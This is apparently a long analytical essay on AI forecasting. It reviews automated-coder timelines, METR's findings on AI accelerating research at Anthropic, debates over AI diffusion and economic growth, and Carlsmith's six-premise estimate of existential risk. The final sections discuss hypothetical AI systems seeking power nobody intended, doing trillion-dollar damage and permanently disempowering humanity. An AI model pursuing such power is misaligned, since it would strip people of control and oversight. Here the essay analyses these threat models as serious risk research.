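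In December 2025 the group released a replacement, the AI Futures Model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than before. The group defines this milestone, which it calls the automated coder, as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median estimate for reaching it was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

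By April 2026 both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, Kokotajlo's to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast trend, and METR's revised task set showed faster growth than the old one. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Earlier, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had put real progress at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a rate that implied an automated coder in 2028.

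In April, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. No measurement establishes which horizon is right, and in August 2026 AI Futures Project listed this as a serious weakness of the method. It was also unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough.

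### The uplift model

The August update added two other ways to locate the automated coder. One extends the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the authors guess would go with full coding automation. The other, which they trust most, uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extrapolate is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every D months, the wait is

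months = D × log₂((target uplift − 1)/(present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20x. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs, counting from August 2026:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Target | Wait | Date |
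|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The choice of target hardly affects the projection, which is an improvement on time horizons. The present uplift affects it a great deal when it is close to 1, because going from 1.04x to 2x takes more doublings than going from 2x to 20x. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. It comes from a METR trial that METR thinks understates the benefit, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x figure comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026.

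The doubling time has the weakest support. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The model they used in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than Anthropic's long-run trend would suggest, and correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower.

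Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. This would not affect the doubling time if they inflated uplift minus 1 by the same factor in both surveys. But the 1.25x was a median among people chosen for their heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4x was a geometric mean, so some of the rise could come from who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

The measure also differs from the milestone it is used to predict. A commenter on the August update asked how any speed-up could show that a company would be willing to fire its programmers. A team might work 20 times faster with AI and still need a person for one essential step. The full AI Futures Model handles this by assuming that AI's share of coding tasks rises along an S-curve until it covers all of them. This assumption is plausible, but it concerns tasks that AI can't yet do.

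All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for slightly more confidence, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Each method estimates how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need, and all three use the same projection of how fast effective compute will grow. The same few people also chose the inputs. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen output from the simple uplift model before setting the uplift inputs.

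Brendan Halstead, another author, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

The August update also made the dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this, and some of the authors had made that assumption while their published notes implied the opposite. To get the probability that an automated coder will exist by 2028, readers have to factor in their own estimate of the chance of a slowdown. This assumption also makes the forecasts harder to grade, because a missed date won't show that the model was wrong if governments or companies do slow development down.

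### When AI speeds up AI research

The best argument for superexponential growth is the feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that improves AI, which is the idea behind an intelligence explosion. The original *AI 2027* model included this loop separately from its assumption that long tasks get progressively easier.

This kind of loop doesn't necessarily produce accelerating growth. Suppose each step of progress makes research s times as fast, but the next step requires h times as much research because the easy discoveries are gone. That step then takes h/s times as long as the last one. If s is 1.2 and h is 1.08, each step takes 10% less time, as on the *AI 2027* curve. If s is 1.2 and h is 1.3, each step takes about 8% more time, even though AI is speeding up research throughout. The argument therefore requires evidence of how quickly research gets harder, as well as evidence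 that AI speeds it up.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's two written conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". First, overall capabilities must be improving, or about to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the cause must plausibly be AI's automation of research rather than more computing power or other inputs. The second condition is essential because a company that doubles its spending on chips will also speed up.

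A METR team examined whether this was happening for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. It interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on models, computing power and staff. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

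This is the best evidence so far for the feedback argument, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x when the analysis includes other companies' models.

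The assessment changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts more than anything else that autumn. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that it implied a 1.7x acceleration due to AI. (On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by November. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They would consider this milestone reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

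An event with a less than 4% chance happened within three months, which suggests that the model's range was too narrow. titotal made the same criticism in 2025, but this time progress was faster than expected. The 1.7x estimate may also be too high. If the true acceleration is 1.4x, the figure that includes other companies' models, and AI's share is still 80%, AI accounts for only about 1.3x, which would have been less surprising.

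Lifland and colleagues projected the new pace in several ways. A straight-line extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing promising experiments, gave July or September 2027. Self-reported uplift gave mid-2028. The AI Futures Model gave February 2027 when restricted to simulations that matched the 1.7x. Requiring the simulations to also match an acceleration of only 1.2x in May gave a later date. All of these methods depend on Anthropic's recent data, so an unusual few months at one company would shift several of the estimates together.

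Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first largely accepted METR's findings but grew less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of the acceleration, but companies also use compute to run experiments, and Tadepalli thinks growth in that use is a likely driver. If so, some of the acceleration came from spending and would continue only as long as spending kept growing. Tadepalli also argues that the study is evidence only about automating AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer usually think the hard part is getting data from other fields, and faster progress at Anthropic is not evidence about how hard that is.

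Several other limits could weaken the loop:

- **Computing power.** AI can speed up the search for better algorithms without producing more chips. The *AI 2027* model handled this by averaging the pace of algorithmic research with a compute pace fixed at 1, so research that went three times as fast only doubled the overall pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow.
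- **Data.** The AI Futures Model assumes that progress on training data keeps up with progress on algorithms. Lifland suspects that this makes its dates slightly too early, at least where AI-generated data is a poor substitute for the real thing.
- **Retraining.** A better training method does nothing until someone trains a model with it. The authors had left this out until August 2026, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely.
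- **Trust.** Halstead thinks it plausible that unreliable reasoning and poor alignment could hold back automation even as technical skill improves.

But the model also omits AI's help in designing and making chips, which would loosen the compute limit. Lifland and Halstead both adjust their own forecasts to allow for this. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

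The strongest test of the feedback argument would be to measure the pace of progress repeatedly, because a single doubling of the pace could be a one-off gain that leaves Anthropic on a faster exponential. If the feedback loop is driving progress, the pace should keep rising even when spending on chips and staff grows no faster than before. The rise should be largest at companies with the best internal models, and it should appear on tasks without clear right answers as well as on coding.

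### When to trust a trend

A projection is more trustworthy when someone knows what drives the trend, when the inputs behind it are still growing, and when it extends only a little beyond the data. The projection of Anthropic's revenue to 2028 fails the first condition, because nothing that drives the company's sales could make them equal the world's output. Projecting METR's time horizons over the next year is more trustworthy. The data go back to 2019, developers know how to train models on tasks that a computer can check, and the computing power behind leading models looks able to keep growing until about 2030. It is reasonable to expect the horizon for such tasks to be several times longer by the end of 2027, although Cotra's experience suggests allowing a wide margin of error.

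The uplift forecast extrapolates 21 months ahead from seven months of survey data. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 covers a shorter period and has a plausible mechanism. But it relies heavily on one study of one company, and nobody yet knows how quickly research gets harder as the easy gains run out. Both forecasts deserve to be taken seriously, but a precise month in either depends mostly on the inputs the forecasters chose.

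## From technical capability to social change

If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the forecasts with the shortest timelines will have been right about what AI can do, but it will still be unclear how soon anything changes in hospitals, law firms or the labour market.

Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of extinction probabilities quoted earlier, expect those changes to take decades even if AI improves quickly. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates a capability from its effects, as the RAND report does, but in four stages: a method works, companies build products on it, people start to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits change around them. The last stage is diffusion in the full sense, the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Narayanan's slides on the essay use programming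 as an example, with the large language model as the method and an AI code editor as a product. Early adopters use such products to make simple apps for themselves, and the wider adaptation comes later.

The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the later stages determine how fast AI changes society, not that AI progress will stall. After the release of GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, some of them warmed to the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that these readers may have misunderstood it.

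Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because developers could extend the practice only as far as safety allowed. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

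Electricity is the standard example of slow organisational change. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened the first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they redesigned their factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

This history shows that a delay of decades is possible, but AI does not need new wiring or buildings, and a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and think it has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They add that having access to a model is different from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day.

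### Paid work

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index, which comes closer to commercial use than most benchmarks. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and is worth $200, Scale AI reports. An AI agent attempts the whole project, and three people compare the result with a professional's work. The agent succeeds if most of them find its work at least as good, according to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm.

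Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 464* that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. In November 2026 Anthropic reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. The top score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

Even a higher score would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the tasks in this index and two similar ones are well defined and mostly self-contained. A working designer also has to find clients, work out what they want and respond when they change their minds.

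But a steady rise in the score could cause a sudden rise in use. Suppose a client can pay a professional $200, or can first try an AI agent, spend $30 on checking its work, and hire the professional if it fails. Ignoring the cost of running the agent, the client's expected saving is

saving = $200 × success rate − $30

At a success rate of 2.5%, the client loses $25 per project. At 16.1% the client gains about $2, and at 41.3% about $53. In about a year, trying the AI first went from losing money to being clearly worthwhile, and the client did not have to reorganise anything. The example assumes that checking the work is cheap, so it fits a product animation much better than a structural drawing. Where checking takes nearly as much skill as doing the work, Narayanan and Kapoor's view that change will be slower is more plausible.

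### Do people work faster with AI?

METR has tried to measure directly how AI affects programmers' speed. Its first trial ran from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

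METR (2026) reported on a second trial that February. It had started in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to save time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
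| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18% less time on a task means working 1.22 times as fast, and taking 4% less means working 1.04 times as fast, which Kokotajlo treated as roughly a lower bound on uplift. Both intervals from the second trial include zero effect.

METR thinks the true benefit is larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

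The 19% slowdown was a careful result about the tools of early 2025 and shouldn't be applied to those of late 2026, though people still cite it as evidence that AI doesn't help programmers. The second trial doesn't provide a reliable number to replace it. Developers' refusal to work without AI shows that they value it, but it is weaker evidence that they are faster with it, because METR found in the first trial that developers' own estimates of their speed-up can be quite unreliable.

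### How many people use it

A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to US Census Bureau survey figures reported by Fortune in December 2026. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60% do. In the third quarter of 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's 2026 survey of companies, 37% reported that AI had some effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown.

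The surveys cover different groups, so their figures can't be read as a single trend, but Gallup's figures show a clear gap between trying AI and relying on it. The gap also existed in August 2024, when 40% of US adults were using generative AI but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours.

Much of the public argument about the speed of adoption comes from mixing these measures. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but for tasks that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. For the average workplace, the late-2026 figures favor Narayanan and Kapoor's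 position. Four years after ChatGPT's release, about one American employee in six uses AI daily.

### Bottlenecks

Even where people do use AI heavily, the parts of a job that it doesn't speed up limit the gain. If AI does a share s of the work k times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

If 80% of a job is done 20 times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job is done 1/(0.2 + 0.8/20), or about 4.2, times as fast. Programmers call this formula Amdahl's law.

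| Share of the job AI speeds up | 20 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9x | 2x |
| 80% | 4.2x | 5x |
| 95% | 10.3x | 20x |
| 99% | 16.8x | 100x |
| 100% | 20x | no limit |

When AI does only part of a job, making it faster soon stops helping much. If AI does 80% of the work, even an instant AI makes the job only 5 times faster, whereas raising the share from 80% to 95% more than doubles the speed. Most of the possible gain therefore comes late, when AI takes over the last few steps, so modest gains before then are weak evidence that later gains will also be modest.

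Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up steps that no longer hold a job back, because earlier software already made them quick. The remaining delays tend to come from regulation or from other people. In law, both sides may work faster and end up producing more paper. The formula assumes that the steps of the job stay the same. A firm that drops or reorganises the slow steps, as factory owners eventually did with electricity, can do better than the table suggests.

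### Small gains or explosive growth

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of hundreds. The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's from 2024. Acemoglu starts from individual tasks and multiplies the share of the economy's work that AI can profitably take on by the average saving on that work. In round numbers, a 14% saving on 5% of the work raises productivity by 0.7%, which is 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that Acemoglu's own result was also about 0.07 points a year. Most of the tasks that AI could affect at the time were low in value or ones it could not yet do reliably.

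That estimate is now out of date because it describes what AI could do before agents could finish day-long software tasks. The method still works with larger inputs. A 30% saving on 40% of the economy's work would raise productivity by 12%, or a little over 1 percentage point a year for a decade. Other economists who made more generous assumptions about AI's reach estimated gains of 0.25 to 1.3 points a year. These gains would be historically large, but the method can't yield explosive growth because it treats AI as a saving on a fixed set of tasks.

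In a standard growth model where a third of income goes to the owners of capital, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26% (2 to the power of one third is 1.26), because the shortage of workers limits growth. Models of explosive growth instead assume that AI and robots could do everything workers do. People could then build more "workers" as well as more machines, and doubling both would double output. Some of that output would pay for the next doubling. If AI also produced new ideas, each doubling could take less time than the one before, through the same kind of feedback as in AI research.

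Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested that AI could raise economic growth to 30% a year or more by the end of the decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in under three years, compared with 28 years at 2.5%. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments for explosive growth, were more cautious. They gave explosive growth roughly even odds by 2100, if someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour.

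That condition separates the two kinds of model. The economy is in the bottom row of the bottleneck table if AI can replace people in practically every task, including research. It stays in one of the rows above if a few essential tasks still need people, or need physical processes that nobody can speed up. Growth figures from 2026 can't show which kind of model is right, because both predict modest growth as long as much of the work still needs people.

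### What economists forecast

Karger and colleagues asked people how far AI would advance by 2030 and, separately, what would happen to the US economy in each case. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected usable answers from 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers. They also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run geopolitical questions. The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted completed it. Weighting the economists' answers to match the experience and location of everyone invited changed the results little, but the researchers could not correct for other differences between people who took part and those who didn't.

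The respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. With slow progress, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. With moderate progress it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. With rapid progress AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI had it as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average the economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. These were their median forecasts:

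| Economists' forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year, 2025–29 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8% | 13% | 24% | 10% |
| Labour productivity growth per year, 2050 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| Workers' share of output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

In the rapid scenario, the economists' median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% a year. The median was 4.0% for superforecasters and 5.3% for AI company staff and policy researchers combined. No group's median was close to 30%. The economists did expect the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 in that scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

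The economists' growth forecasts for the rapid scenario are hard to reconcile with the scenario itself. It assumes that by 2030 machines can do most work better than people and at no greater cost, yet the median forecast has the economy growing twenty years later at about the rate of the post-war boom. For that to happen, AI would have to spread very slowly or face bottlenecks that it couldn't remove within two decades. The economists' reasons included the long lag with electrification, limits on energy and chips, and an ageing population. Karger and colleagues also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical data that the survey displayed prominently. The economists were much less sure about this scenario than their median implies, as their pooled forecasts gave a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year by the late 2040s.

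The answers also predate most of 2026. Agents now often finish day-long tasks, which suggests that AI is close to or already past the slow scenario's 2030 level on software.

Karger and colleagues then asked whether experts disagree mainly about AI or mainly about economics. Another economist, Tom Cunningham, had argued in 2025 that the disagreement was mostly about how capable AI would become. To test this, they pooled the economists' forecasts into one wide distribution and split its variance, a measure of spread, into four parts. For GDP growth to 2030 the split was:

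| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. About 98% of the disagreement (16.1 out of 16.4) is about how AI would affect the economy, and hardly any is about how fast AI will advance, which contradicts Cunningham.

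The result is less decisive than it looks. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, and the calculation would then count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. The calculation also combined the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of those two is likelier as economic too. Estimates of the rapid scenario's probability also had little room to affect growth forecasts. The middle half of economists gave it a probability between 7% and 20%, and they expected it to add around a percentage point to growth, so moving from one end of that range to the other changes the forecast by only about 0.13 points. The study is good evidence that mainstream economists disagree about diffusion and its effects, but weaker evidence about why Aschenbrenner and Acemoglu disagree, since hardly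 anyone in the sample expected anything like what Aschenbrenner does.

### Does slow adoption mean low risk?

Mass unemployment requires a great many employers to adopt AI, so the Census Bureau's adoption figures are direct evidence of how near it is. Average adoption rates are much less informative about harms that a few users can cause. If 1,000 people want to carry out cyberattacks and 1% of them adopt a powerful new tool, ten attackers have the tool despite the group's negligible adoption rate.

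Kapoor and Narayanan accept in *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their optimism about misuse depends on a separate argument, that defenders can also use AI and often have the advantage. Programs that search software for weaknesses have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them, but defenders have benefited more than attackers, partly because they have fuller access to their own systems. The bottleneck formula also applies to attackers. In biology, an attacker who gets good advice from an AI still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA whether or not AI played any part.

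The problem with this reply is that defences also take time to spread. A security team at a large technology company can start using a new model within days, but a school or small hospital must first find the money, the staff and a time when it can take its systems offline. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of organisational change to be slow. They describe schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and they note that when computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while and teenagers brought down major websites. They also consider the US government's record on this kind of preparation poor. They estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access to the best models gives defenders a few months at most. They take this as a reason to invest in defence now, but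 it is equally a reason to expect a dangerous period after each large jump in capability. The length of that period will depend on how long the slowest of the important defenders take to adapt.

Average adoption is even less relevant to what happens inside an AI company. The AI Futures Project argues that the pace of change depends on the most aggressive adopters, and that the most important ones to watch are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation of how they use their own models, and they know best how to use them. The AI Futures Project is right about this, since AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, while three quarters of American businesses don't use it at all. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis.

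Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks come from deploying AI, but a company that lets AI agents write its code and run its experiments has already deployed them, whether or not anyone else has. They also argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, such as regulation, access to resources and the need for real-world experiments, so a model can't remove them by improving its own design. The AI Futures Project replies that a superintelligence could remove them, for example by influencing the officials who set the rules. Neither side has evidence about systems that don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a footnote to their guide, that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself in a continuing loop. METR's finding that AI had sped up progress at Anthropic is modest evidence pointing toward such a loop.

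Growth statistics might not give any warning of a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, has said that the most likely course is growth of 5% a year until the moment that happens. Someone who believes this can accept every adoption figure from 2026 and still expect the same outcome. A critic has to show that an AI inside one company could not gain the power to kill everyone, and surveys of other workplaces don't help to show that.

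## From powerful AI to catastrophe: multiplying uncertain premises

Whether an AI could gain that much power bears on the fourth link of the chain, from social change to catastrophe. Most attempts to estimate the probability of this link follow Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he examined one route to existential catastrophe, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have. He split this route into six premises and gave each a probability.

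The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
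|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
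| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true. The 40% for premise 5, for example, applies only if power-seeking AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

Carlsmith's main doubt about premise 2 is that collections of narrow tools might do the work instead. On premise 3, he notes that developers choose systems by how they behave in tests, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives, but he expects testing to reveal many of the problems. On premise 4, he expects smaller accidents to give some warning but doubts that every developer would heed it.

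Small changes to the premises' probabilities change the result a lot. Subtracting ten percentage points from each one lowers the result to 1.6%. Adding ten points to each, with premise 6 capped at 100%, raises it to 12.7%, about eight times as high. Few people could say whether they believe a premise like premise 3 at 40% or at 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

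In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this has no new probabilities for the premises, so readers can't tell which of them he had changed his mind about.

### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to review the report and give their own probabilities. They first answered alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and updated their forecasts in May 2023. Carlsmith published the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

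| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate as stated | about 5% | 1% |

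The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, which multiply to 42% on their numbers and 21% on his. They were far more optimistic about the last three, which multiply to 0.5% on their numbers and 25% on his. So they thought dangerous systems were quite likely to exist, but that people would almost certainly stop them before humanity lost control.

Their overall estimate is also five times the product of their medians. This can happen without an arithmetic mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises. Ann gives 10% and 90%, Ben gives 90% and 10%, and Cat gives 10% and 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median of the products is 9%.

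Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he had already allowed for thoughtful people giving lower numbers, and he was unsure how far to trust their track record when the questions are about events decades away. He also regards premise 6 as largely a question of ethics, where forecasting skill helps less.

### Two ways to get a chain wrong

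One error is forgetting to multiply the probabilities. A person who hears a story in six steps and finds each step likely tends to find the whole story likely. But if each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 26% chance. Forecasters can catch this error by listing everything that has to happen, estimating the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and comparing the product with their initial estimate.

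The opposite error is to split a claim into many steps and underestimate the probability of each, so that any conclusion would look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* gives a well-known example. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the estimate would have been 14%.

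Reluctance to give very high probabilities also lowers the final estimate. If someone splits a claim that should get 50% into ten steps and cautiously gives each 90%, the product is 35%. With twenty steps it is 12%, and each step would need almost 97% to bring the product back to 50%.

One way to check whether the number of steps is biasing the answer is to merge some of them and see whether it changes. Carlsmith's shorter version has three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and also comes to about 5%. That is only mildly reassuring, because he was already used to thinking in six steps. Another check is to estimate the conclusion directly before multiplying. If that estimate is much higher than the product, some of the premises' probabilities are probably set too low. It also helps to imagine reading in the news that the earlier premises have come true before judging the next one. Carlsmith warns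 against giving up on steps altogether, since a claim that hasn't been split up can hide how many things it requires.

A chain of premises can also leave out other routes to catastrophe. For example, a developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who put the risk above 77%, had a more basic objection. He thinks survival, rather than catastrophe, requires many things to go right. Suppose it requires four: a working method of alignment, its use by every leading developer, good security against theft, and governments that respond in time. If each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of survival is 41% and the chance of catastrophe is 59%. Carlsmith did write a version of his argument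 about avoiding catastrophe, but he got its numbers by subtracting the old ones from 100%, so it necessarily gives the same estimate.

The right framing depends on whether the safeguards can substitute for one another. If any one safeguard is enough to prevent catastrophe, it happens only when all of them fail, but if every safeguard is essential, a single failure is enough to cause it. Whether they can substitute for one another depends on facts about AI and institutions, not on how the premises are arranged.

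### Averages that differ by a factor of hundreds

Combining several estimates also poses a problem, because the result depends on which average is used. Suppose one expert puts a risk at 10% and another at 0.001%. The arithmetic mean (half the sum of the estimates) is about 5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 0.1%. The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest estimates, and a single tiny estimate can greatly lower the geometric mean.

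The choice matters a great deal in Zachary Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which collects base rates that might apply to superhuman AI. These are some of the weighted averages:

| Reference class | What it measures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, much more intelligent species | Share of resources it controls | 5.99% | 0.0141% |
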